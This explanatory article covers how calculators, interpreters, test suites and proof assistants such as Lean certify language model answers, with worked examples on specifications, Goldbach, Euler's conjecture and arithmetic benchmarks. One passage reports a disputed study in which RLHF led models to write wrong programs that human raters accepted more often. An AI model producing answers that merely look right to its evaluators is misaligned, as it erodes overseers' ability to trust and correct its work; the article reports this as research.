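# Code execution, calculators and proof assistants as ground-truth oracles for model answers

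## What is a ground-truth oracle, and what does each kind certify?

A ground-truth oracle is a procedure that determines whether an answer is right, regardless of what any person or model believes. The most familiar one is a calculator, which gives the same result for 1241 × 123 whatever the user expects. Three other kinds matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An interpreter is software that runs a computer program and returns its output. A test suite is a set of inputs with expected outputs, used to accept or reject a program. A proof assistant is software in which people, and recently models, write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Developers use these tools to catch mistakes in models' answers and to decide which answers to reward in training.

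In software testing, an oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a program's output is correct, according to the literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026). The review's running example is a small program that should return "true" for leap years. For 1900 it returns "false", which is right because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The tester has to get that rule from somewhere other than the program. A "ground truth" oracle never errs. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) treats it as an ideal that is hard to obtain in practice and that working oracles approximate. A working oracle can err by passing a wrong answer (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject).

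### Why belief is a poor judge

Ground-truth oracles matter because neither language models nor the people who rate them reliably tell true from false. A language model learns by predicting how human text continues, which, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. The two goals conflict wherever people often write something false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models of the day on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. Those scores are five years old, but the explanation Lin and colleagues favoured concerns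 the training objective, under which a larger model learns its training text better, including the mistakes.

TruthfulQA calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the text the model learned from, and distinguishes it from a failure to learn. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812. The product is 152,643, and the error doesn't come from a popular misconception. A calculator fixes that error completely but can't correct the answer about knuckles, because only some questions have an answer that a machine can check. The two kinds of error are harder to separate than they seem, because people have misconceptions about arithmetic too, as the coat example below shows.

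Human ratings help only to the extent that raters can tell which answers are right. Developers commonly adjust a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and further training pushes the model towards the sort of answer that rates highly, which may only look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave computing students ten minutes to judge each program a model had written, and let them run the code. After RLHF, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

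That result is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they concede in the ICLR Blogposts version that their own evidence is partial. The rise after training is therefore weak evidence for now. The same experiment's figure from before the disputed training looks safer. The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs written by a model that had not gone through RLHF.

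A second model used in place of the human rater can also be misled by layout and confident prose, which have no effect on a calculator. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five AI models marked physics answers written by GPT-3.5, and on 13 questions all five gave full marks where the human marker gave zero. The answers had plausible numbers and sensible formatting but were wrong, often by a factor of ten or because of a missing unit conversion. On some questions the models gave full marks even when given the correct solution. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic marker built on OpenAI's o3 model gave high scores to some proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim, though it scored solutions too low about as often as too high.

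### Asking for a certificate

Computer scientists have long dealt with unreliable sources by requiring something checkable along with the answer. The object that the checker inspects is called a certificate. It can be an expression, a program with its output, a formal proof, or a "witness", which is extra data that makes an answer easy to confirm.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor to show how a witness works. Suppose a program returns 21 as the largest whole number that divides both 1071 and 462. Two divisions confirm that 21 divides both (1071 is 51 × 21, and 462 is 22 × 21), but a larger number might too. So the program also returns a witness, the integers −3 and 7, for which −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = −3213 + 3234 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 21. A reader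 can therefore confirm the answer without seeing the program's code, and the check is the same whether the answer came from a buggy program, a stranger or a language model.

Such a certificate shows only that the output is correct "for this particular input" (*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, 2019), and the same program may give a wrong answer for the next pair of numbers. The checker must also be correct, so its designers either keep it simple enough that a person can see that it works or write a formal proof that it does.

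### What each verdict covers

A calculator certifies the value of an expression. It can certify that 1241 × 123 is 152,643, but not that there was a good reason to multiply those numbers.

An interpreter certifies that a particular program gave a particular output on a particular input. People tend to read more into a clean run than this. For example, a leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 will return "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. It will show no error message, because the computer has done exactly what the program specifies. An error message is evidence of a fault in the program, but its absence is very little evidence that the program is correct.

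A test suite certifies that a program agreed with the expected outputs on the inputs tried. The faulty leap-year program passes on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and only a test on a year like 1900 exposes it. A machine compares the outputs, but a person usually wrote down the expected ones, so the result depends partly on what that person believed the program should return. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each piece of software has a single true oracle, because software engineering is partly a social process and engineers may disagree about the right behaviour. Such disagreement matters little for leap years, but it does matter for a program that decides which customers qualify for a refund. Of the four, the test suite fits the definition of an oracle least comfortably, because its verdict is independent of belief only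 once somebody has settled the expected outputs.

A proof assistant certifies that a formal statement follows from stated axioms, which the system accepts without proof. A formal statement is a claim written in the proof assistant's own language. A proof can cover more cases than testing can: a test suite could confirm that a million pairs of odd numbers have even sums, but one formal proof covers every such pair.

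Lean, the proof assistant most used in recent AI work, is also a programming language. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean reference manual. Mathlib, the Lean mathematical library (de Moura, 2025), is a shared collection of definitions and theorems that new proofs build on. Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, accepts or rejects every proof and, according to the manual, does nothing else.

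When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that the file declares or imports. Lean has three standard axioms, which its developers regard as harmless. An author can add others, and a theorem that depends on an added axiom is only as trustworthy as that axiom. In their guidance on checking proofs, Lean's developers stress the difference between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. The kernel checks the proof's validity, and they say its result is useful to someone who already believes that the formal statement matches the informal claim.

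### From the question to the answer

Using any oracle to answer a question in ordinary words takes three steps. Someone translates the question into a formal object, such as an expression, a program or a formal statement. A machine checks or runs that object and returns a result, and someone then turns the result into an answer in words. The machine's guarantee covers only the second step. When a language model uses a tool, the model usually does the first and third steps itself.

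The translation produces a specification, which is the precise statement, test or formula that stands in for the question.

A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and we want to find its original price. Two short programs seem plausible, where "/" means division and "*" means multiplication.

| | Dividing | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was the price before the discount? | What was the price before the discount? |
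| Translation | 80 / 0.8 | 80 * 1.2 |
| Machine check | Runs without error | Runs without error |
| Result | 100 | 96 |
| Answer in words | The coat cost $100. | The coat cost $96. |

If a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, $80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was 80 / 0.8 = $100. Multiplying $80 by 1.2 gives $96, which is too low because it adds 20% of the sale price, less than the shop took off. This is a natural mistake, and a model trained on human text has presumably seen it many times. A calculator doesn't catch it, because 80 × 1.2 is 96. Proving the equation in a proof assistant doesn't catch it either. Lean's kernel will accept proofs of both 80 / 0.8 = 100 and 80 × 1.2 = 96, because both are true and neither includes how the numbers relate to the coat's price.

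A better specification catches the mistake. Let p be the original price and require that p − 0.2 × p = 80. Substituting p = 100 gives 100 − 20 = 80, which passes the check, while p = 96 gives 96 − 19.20 = 76.80, which fails. A test would also catch it. A $50 coat with 20% off costs $40, so a program that recovers original prices must return 50 when given 40. Dividing by 0.8 returns 50, but multiplying by 1.2 returns 48 and fails the test. In both cases a person has formalized more of the question, so the machine can reject answers it couldn't reject before.

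Someone always has to translate the problem, however, in this case by reading "after a 20% discount" as p − 0.2 × p = 80. A hurried reader might take $80 as the price on the tag and work out 80 − 0.2 × 80 = 64, and the tool would confirm that arithmetic too. A good specification makes the translation short and plain enough for a person to compare with the original words, which takes seconds for the coat problem but can require an expert for research mathematics.

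People make the same mistake with proof assistants. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), a few participants wrote the formal statement incorrectly and then correctly proved their own version of it. The study had only three or four people for each problem and condition, too few to give a useful rate. One participant's problem was to find the whole numbers x for which 12x and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 15. The solutions are 2, 7, 12 and so on, in steps of five. The participant proved that every solution has this form but left out the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. The grader found the half that was included correct but marked the whole answer wrong.

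The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, ends with the question "Does your work prove what you claim it proves?" A Lean user can easily write down the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and name it without proving it. A user can also easily prove some complicated but unrelated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, after the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathlib contains a formal version of the real conjecture, which its maintainers have checked is a correct translation. In November 2026 the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a Lean proof of the hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude. Their announcement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies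 that "both the statement and the proof" are correct.

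## Which questions can a machine check settle?

A machine can settle a question only if the right answer has a certificate that the machine can check. How hard a question looks doesn't reliably show whether it has such a certificate or how easy the certificate is to check. The table below sorts questions by the certificate that would settle them, and its last column lists what people still have to trust after the machine accepts an answer. Every row also depends on translating the question correctly, as the coat problem did, so the last column mentions translation only where it is the main concern.

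| Kind of question | Example | What would settle it | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed calculation | What is 1241 × 123? | The expression and its value | The calculator |
| Finite search | Is every even number from 4 to 1,000 the sum of two primes? | A program that tries every case, with its output | That the program skipped no case and the hardware ran it correctly |
| Existence | Can four fifth powers add up to a fifth power? | One example, if the answer is yes | The arithmetic on that example |
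| All cases | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | A proof if the answer is yes, one exception if it is no | The proof checker, the axioms and the formal statement |
| A program on every input | Does this program get every leap year right? | A proof about the program's code | That the specification describes what the user wanted |
| The world | Did the shop sell more coats in May than in June? | No certificate, only records that support an answer | The records and whoever kept them |

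### One example against every example

A single example can prove an existence claim, but it can only disprove a claim about all cases, not prove it. According to the website Open Culture (2018), the mathematician Leonhard Euler proposed in 1769 that, for any n above 2, it takes at least n nth powers of positive whole numbers to add up to another nth power. Three cubes can add up to a cube, as in 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³, but under Euler's rule two never can. Fifth powers would require at least five.

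Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, reported that a computer search had found four:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

"Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers" is two sentences long, and a reader with a calculator can check its equation, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, in a couple of minutes. The four powers on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is 144⁵. The result holds regardless of Euler's reputation or the 197 years in which nobody had found an exception.

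Euler's conjecture implies that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ refutes it. One exception is enough to refute any claim about all cases, because the negation of such a claim is that an exception exists. A supporting example can't prove the claim, because it leaves every other case open.

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 100 is 3 + 97. Euler called it "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it", and nobody has proved it since, according to a post on the blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026).

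*Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) reports a computer check that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸, about two billion billion cases, is the sum of two primes. For each number, the program looked for the pair containing the smallest possible prime. The largest such prime was 9,781, needed for 3,325,581,707,333,960,528, according to the project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*.

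There is better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture than the length of the list. A formula that Hardy and Littlewood conjectured in the 1920s predicts how many ways each even number can be split into two primes. The number of ways tends to grow, and near 10¹⁰ it is in the tens of millions. The project's page reports that a refined version of the formula is off by at most 40,150 for every even number up to 10¹⁰. For the conjecture to fail further on, the number of ways would have to drop from a very large number to zero. That is a good reason to believe the conjecture, but it isn't a certificate, because the formula is unproved.

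Some patterns in the primes do break after holding for longer than this. A function called li estimates how many primes there are below any given number. For a million, its estimate is 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact check on a personal website, the estimate is never too low for any number up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Checking examples up to 10¹⁹ would therefore wrongly suggest that the estimate is never too low.

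Checking cases could not prove the Riemann Hypothesis either, because it covers infinitely many of them. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and in 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed it for trillions of these points, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The question stayed open until the Lean proof of November 2026.

### Searches that finish

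Lander and Parkin's first sentence also claims that their example is the smallest, which a calculator can't settle. Confirming this requires trying every smaller combination. A smaller example would add up to 143⁵ or less, so none of its four numbers could be above 142. That leaves about 17.7 million combinations, which a modern laptop can check quickly. Readers who don't repeat the search are trusting a 1966 program and the machine that ran it, but they can check the equation themselves.

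Search programs do sometimes have bugs. In *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested the conjecture up to 10¹³ on graphics processors, then found two faults in how concurrent parts of the program coordinated. Llorente-Saguer fixed them, withdrew the results from a four-processor set-up and ran the range again.

Trust in the Goldbach search to 4 × 10¹⁸ also depends partly on trust in its code. The search took the equivalent of about 782 years on a single processor core, spread over many machines, and the project double-checked only the first tenth of the range. In principle the program could have printed, for every even number, a pair of primes that add up to it, so that nobody would need to trust the code, but the list would have had two billion billion lines.

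### Programs on every input

Running a program checks only the inputs chosen, so a claim about every input needs a proof. In the programming language Dafny, the programmer states what the code must achieve, and a solver called Z3 tries to prove that it does. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested seven models with downloadable weights on writing Dafny programs for 11 algorithmic problems. Given only a plain description of each problem, five of the seven failed on all of them. The paper attributes much of the failure to the difficulty of working out the formal conditions from scratch. The sample is small, but the result suggests that proving claims about every input can be difficult in practice even when a proof exists.

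Someone also has to judge whether the conditions are the right ones. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes Astrogator, a system for verifying code in Ansible, a language for setting up computers. Astrogator turns the user's request into a formal query that reads almost like English, and the user accepts or rejects the query before the verifier compares the code with it. The user therefore has to read the query carefully instead of trusting the generated code.

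### Limits that better software won't remove

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. The best-known version of Turing's argument is about whether a program will ever stop, a question now called the halting problem.

No checker can report correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Then it does the opposite, running forever if the checker reports "stops" and stopping if it reports "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker reports about it, so the checker is wrong.

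A short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a checker that could tell whether any program eventually stops would settle the conjecture. Running the program might never settle it, because however long it has run, it could still stop at the next number.

The same limit applies to checking whether programs are correct. Suppose we take any program that prints nothing and add a last line that prints a wrong answer. The new program gives a wrong answer exactly when the old one stops, so a tool that could always tell whether a program gives a wrong answer would also solve the halting problem. No single method can therefore check all programs, but people routinely prove that particular programs are correct.

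Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and definite enough for a machine to apply, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding axioms can make some of these statements provable, but others will remain unprovable. The standard axioms also leave open the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that those axioms can't refute it, and Paul Cohen later showed that they can't prove it, assuming they are consistent. A proof assistant that relies on them can't certify either answer, however good the model writing the proofs is.

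The mathematician Peter Lynch explains in The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* that if the conjecture can be neither proved nor refuted, it must be true. If it were false, some even number greater than 2 would not be the sum of two primes, and a finite search through the smaller primes would prove this. Lynch sees no solid reason to think that the conjecture is unprovable.

Other questions could be settled by a finite search, but the search is too long to run. Extending the Goldbach search a thousandfold would take roughly 780,000 years on one core at the same speed. Counting primes one by one up to 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, to see li's estimate fail, would mean going more than 10²⁹⁷ times as far as the Goldbach search, so mathematicians had to prove that the estimate fails.

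### Claims about the world

Running a program on a dataset can settle what a calculation gives, but not whether the data are correct. Suppose a shop's file lists its coat sales for five days as 12, 9, 11, 90 and 8. A program will correctly report an average of 26, but if someone typed 90 when the shop had sold 9, the true average is 9.8. A check could flag 90 as unusual, but only the till receipts, or someone who was there, can show what the shop sold.

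Readers pointed out two mistakes in the Explaining Science post on Goldbach, only one of which a machine check could have settled. The post gave 7 + 93 and 13 + 87 as ways of writing 100 as the sum of two primes. Both sums are right, but a calculator shows that 93 is 3 × 31 and 87 is 3 × 29, so neither is prime. The post also included a portrait of another mathematician, Hermann Grassmann, in place of Goldbach's, because one of the blogger's sources had mislabelled it. A program could compare the picture with other labelled portraits, but somebody would have to trust those labels.

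The evidence for historical claims is generally documents and testimony. A machine can retrieve them or check that a quotation matches its source, but it can't confirm that the source is right.

No program can settle a value judgment, such as whether a coat is good value. A program can find the cheapest waterproof coat in a list, which may be a sensible substitute for the original question, but whoever chose "cheapest" and "waterproof" has already made that judgment.

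### Taking a mixed answer apart

Most real answers combine several of these kinds of claim. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what happened to Euler's conjecture and gets this reply: "In 1769 Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to make a fifth power. Lander and Parkin disproved this in 1966 with 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. It is the smallest counterexample, and one of the most elegant results in number theory."

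| Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The equation is true | A calculator |
| The equation disproves the conjecture as the reply states it | One step of logic, which a proof assistant can check |
| There is no smaller counterexample | A search through 17.7 million combinations |
| Euler made the conjecture in 1769 | Nothing a machine can run; historical documents support it |
| Lander and Parkin found the counterexample in 1966 | Their published paper, which is also historical evidence |
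| The result is among the most elegant in number theory | Nothing; it is a matter of taste |

Lander and Parkin's paper has the same division. It cites L. E. Dickson's history of number theory for the claim that the conjecture was Euler's, so the reader has to trust Dickson on that point, but it cites no source for the equation, which the reader can check by calculation.

Splitting up the reply also shows that it never specifies positive whole numbers. If zero is allowed, 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 0⁵ + 1⁵ = 1⁵ is a much smaller counterexample, and a search program that starts from zero would report that the third claim is false. That result would be correct for the question as written, so a person who knows what Euler meant has to restrict the search to positive whole numbers for it to be useful.

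It is unclear how much of what people ask chatbots belongs in the checkable rows, and researchers' test sets give only a rough idea. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) graded answers to eleven test sets. It used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for three of them, ran code against test cases for one, and checked for an exact match with a stored answer for two. For the other five, which cover trivia, common sense, medicine and similar subjects, it used a language model to compare each answer with the stored one. Test sets probably overstate how much of ordinary use a machine could check, because their questions already have agreed answers. Except where the researchers ran code, the machine compared each answer with one written in advance, and a new question from a user doesn't come with one.

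## How far do calculators and code execution reduce arithmetic errors?

Running a calculation on a machine removes nearly all arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct the choice of a wrong calculation, such as adding 20% to the sale price of the coat. Machine calculation made a large difference in 2022, when models often planned the solution to a school maths problem correctly but got the sums wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 seldom get ordinary sums wrong, so a calculator adds little for them, though writing and running programs still helps with problems that need a long search.

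### Why language models slip on arithmetic

A language model has no built-in multiplication routine. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a short chunk of text, such as a word or a few digits), and it normally starts a number from the left, which is the wrong end for arithmetic. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) writes the schoolbook method as a rule for each column: add up the digit products that belong there, add the carry from the column to the right, write down the last digit of the total and carry the rest. For 47 × 36 the rule gives:

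| Column | Digit products | With the carry | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 45 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 3 = 12 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The product is 1,692. A model that answers straight away has to write the leading 1 first, although that digit depends on the carries from the other columns. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, compared with four here.

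*Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones. Independent random errors alone would not cause so steep a fall. If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of getting N steps right is (1 − p)^N (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026, *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*). Three-digit multiplication takes nine digit products, so 59% accuracy implies an error rate of about 5.7% per product. At that rate, GPT-4 should still have got about 39% of the four-digit problems right, since each takes 16 products.

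A better explanation is that the model had nowhere to keep its intermediate results. In research described in the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, small models trained on four-digit multiplication in the standard way stayed below 1% accuracy, whether they had two layers or twelve. After the researchers made one change, a two-layer model reached 99%, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication*. The researchers could see from its inner workings that it had learned to store partial products and retrieve them later. Larger models can also store intermediate results in the text they write, which is one reason they do better when they show their working.

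Models also make mistakes on long sums, even though each column involves only two digits and a carry. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, found that accuracy fell as the numbers got longer in every frontier model tested. Misaligning the numbers and failing to carry correctly accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. Misalignment was often related to how the tokens split up the digits. The carrying errors looked largely like independent random failures, so the formula (1 − p)^N suits addition better than multiplication.

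When language models multiply incorrectly, their answers tend to look right. In an example from *Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611, which is one wrong digit and an error of about 1%. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small downloadable models on 16,991 multiplications and found that the wrong answers from one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1% on average. A reader making a rough estimate would not notice an error of that size.

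### Calculator calls inside the text

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained versions of GPT-3 on solutions in which double angle brackets marked many of the calculations. When a trained model wrote an expression and an equals sign inside these brackets, a calculator supplied the result instead of the model.

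*Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) shows the notation on a problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May:

| The model writes | The calculator runs | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| `Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=` | `48/2` | `24` |
| `Natalia sold 48+24 = <<48+24=` | `48+24` | `72` |

After each result, the model closes the brackets, copies the number and continues the sentence. The calculator runs only on expressions that the model has marked correctly. If a calculation fails or takes too long, the model generates the result itself. Cobbe and colleagues found minor bugs in their calculator, which lowered their scores by less than 1% in most experiments.

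A calculator can't correct a model that mixes up its units, as one published sample shows. Bob spends $27,000, split between three schools, on books that cost $500 per hundred, and the question is how many books each school gets. Each school's share is $9,000 and each book costs $5, so the answer is 1,800. Several of the models divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, and two then divided by three and answered 18. The calculator did both divisions correctly, but the models treated 54 as the number of books when it was the number of hundred-book lots.

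### Writing a program instead

In 2022, two groups had a model write a whole program and ran it to get the answer. *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt gives the model a few problems solved step by step in words to imitate. The PAL prompt also contains solved problems, but their steps are written in Python and their final answers are left out.

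One of their examples is a bakery that bakes 200 loaves and sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, after which a grocery store returns 6. With a chain of thought, the model worked out 200 − 132 − 6 and answered 62. That subtraction is correct, but the returned loaves should have gone back on the shelf. A program in the PAL style would be:

```python
baked = 200
morning_sales = 93
afternoon_sales = 39
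returns = 6
answer = baked - morning_sales - afternoon_sales + returns
```

Python runs these lines and returns 74. The model does nothing after writing the program, so it cannot miscalculate or copy the result wrongly.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, tested nearly the same method. Both groups used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and their scores on GSM8K agree closely:

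| How Codex answered | Gao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, without working | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Chain of thought, with a calculator correcting the equations | not tested | 65.4% |
| Program, run by Python | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| Program, with the model working out the result itself | 23.2% | not tested |

The last row shows that the gain didn't come from the Python format alone. Codex could write a correct program and still fail to work out its output.

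The calculator added 2.3 percentage points and the program 8.5, possibly for two reasons. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gain from their calculator to its rigid processing, which missed many of the calculations it should have corrected. Writing code also seems to change how well the model sets up the problem. When Gao and colleagues replaced variable names such as "bagel_cost" with single letters in the prompt, accuracy dropped from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain-of-thought prompting. When they had the model write the whole solution as one expression, accuracy dropped to 47.8%. Python runs all of these versions equally well, so the lost points must come from worse programs.

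The method also needs a model that can write code. An early general-purpose model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with a chain of thought and 8.6% with programs. Its stronger successor, text-davinci-002, scored 46.9% with a chain of thought and 65.8% with programs.

Programs can do more than a calculator because they can repeat a step many times and use other software, such as SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Chen and colleagues give the example of a calculation with 50 additions. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting all 50 right, but a few lines of Python can do the calculation exactly. In their tests, writing programs helped most on questions about company finances, which involve numbers in the millions. Codex's accuracy on FinQA, a set of such questions, rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

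A program's result sometimes has to be converted into the form the question requires. In one problem used by Chen and colleagues, a program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer should be a time of day. If the trains set off at 11 a.m., they meet at 1:03 p.m., because 0.05 hours is three minutes. For such problems, Chen and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model for a last step in words, where the model can again make mistakes. They also had to stop the model's programs from importing other modules, because a program can delete files.

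### Large numbers

Gao and colleagues built GSM-Hard to separate arithmetic from understanding, replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. (The paper's running text gives 20.1% and 61.5% for GSM-Hard.) They also compared the model's reasoning on 25 questions before and after the change and found it nearly identical in 16, so arithmetic was probably the cause of failure in most of the 25.

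One weakness of GSM-Hard is that most of its reference answers came from PAL's own programs. When a program had answered the original question correctly, Gao and colleagues put in the new number and ran it again. A program that was right by luck the first time could therefore have produced a wrong reference answer that favours PAL. They checked 25 of the reused programs by hand and found no mistakes, so this is a small concern.

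The other weakness is that some questions stopped making sense. One has a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and asks how many are yellow. The model's chain of thought set up the calculation as the question directs but answered −55,828,829, when the correct result is −46,593,607. Python would have returned the correct result without an error, and the test would presumably have marked it right, though a person would have said that the question contains a mistake.

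Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so PAL's drop of nearly 11 points must mean that the larger numbers led to some worse programs or that some of the reference answers are wrong.

### The errors that remain

Chen and colleagues reviewed 198 numerical questions that their method got wrong on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and the text around them. In 47%, the program used a wrong value, for example from the wrong place in the table. In 33% it used the right values in a wrong formula, and in 15% it did both. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct answers that the scoring had rejected. None of the 198 was a calculation error, so a better calculator could not have fixed any of them.

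This is expected, since the program does all the calculation, but the proportions are useful. The most common fault was picking up the wrong number, which a reader can catch by comparing the first few lines of the program with the source. A wrong formula is harder to spot because the reader has to work out the right one. The program helps in both cases because it shows each value and operation.

### Long arithmetic without a tool

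Since 2024, models have learned to write out long working before they answer, which has removed many of the errors that calculators used to fix. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models at different levels of this reasoning, counting an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits matched. Between minimal and maximum reasoning, GPT-5 improved from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication and from 6.6% to 91.4% on division. Standard deviation, which takes many steps to calculate, remained hard, with only 34.4% of answers right even at maximum reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much less on multiplication, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

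Accuracy on long multiplications still collapses in tests where models do little reasoning. Balter and colleagues measure the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. The models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, often had close to zero accuracy above that score. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online test that asked each model for seven products five times. The hardest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, scores 324. In an earlier round, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini failed only on that product. The questions are fixed and public, so newer models could have seen the answers in training.

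*Sketchpad* (November 2026) made a stricter comparison, giving each system 20 problems at each of several lengths. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all set to high reasoning, got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits. On sums of 1,000-digit numbers, they got 19, 17 and 9 out of 20 right, respectively. The models presumably worked without a calculator, since a program can add 1,000-digit numbers exactly.

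If slips are independent, a model that gets 9 of 20 thousand-column sums right slips about once in 1,250 columns. At one slip in 100 columns, which would be good for a person, it would almost never get such a sum right.

Models with downloadable weights lag behind. On 20-digit products, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20 out of 20 right, Mistral-Large-4 got 7, Gemma 4 31B got 5 and gpt-oss-120b got 3. None of the four got more than two of the 1,000-digit sums right. People who run a smaller model on their own computer still have good reason to give it a calculator.

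### The same model with and without Python

Some comparisons now find almost no gain. *EngTrace* (2025, since updated with newer models) offered Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini a Python interpreter on 450 engineering problems. Neither model's scores moved by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5 already scored near the top of the scale, yet it called the interpreter on two thirds of the problems. GPT-5.4 mini did make fewer arithmetic slips on the way to correct answers. The models chose when to use the tool, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had to use it.

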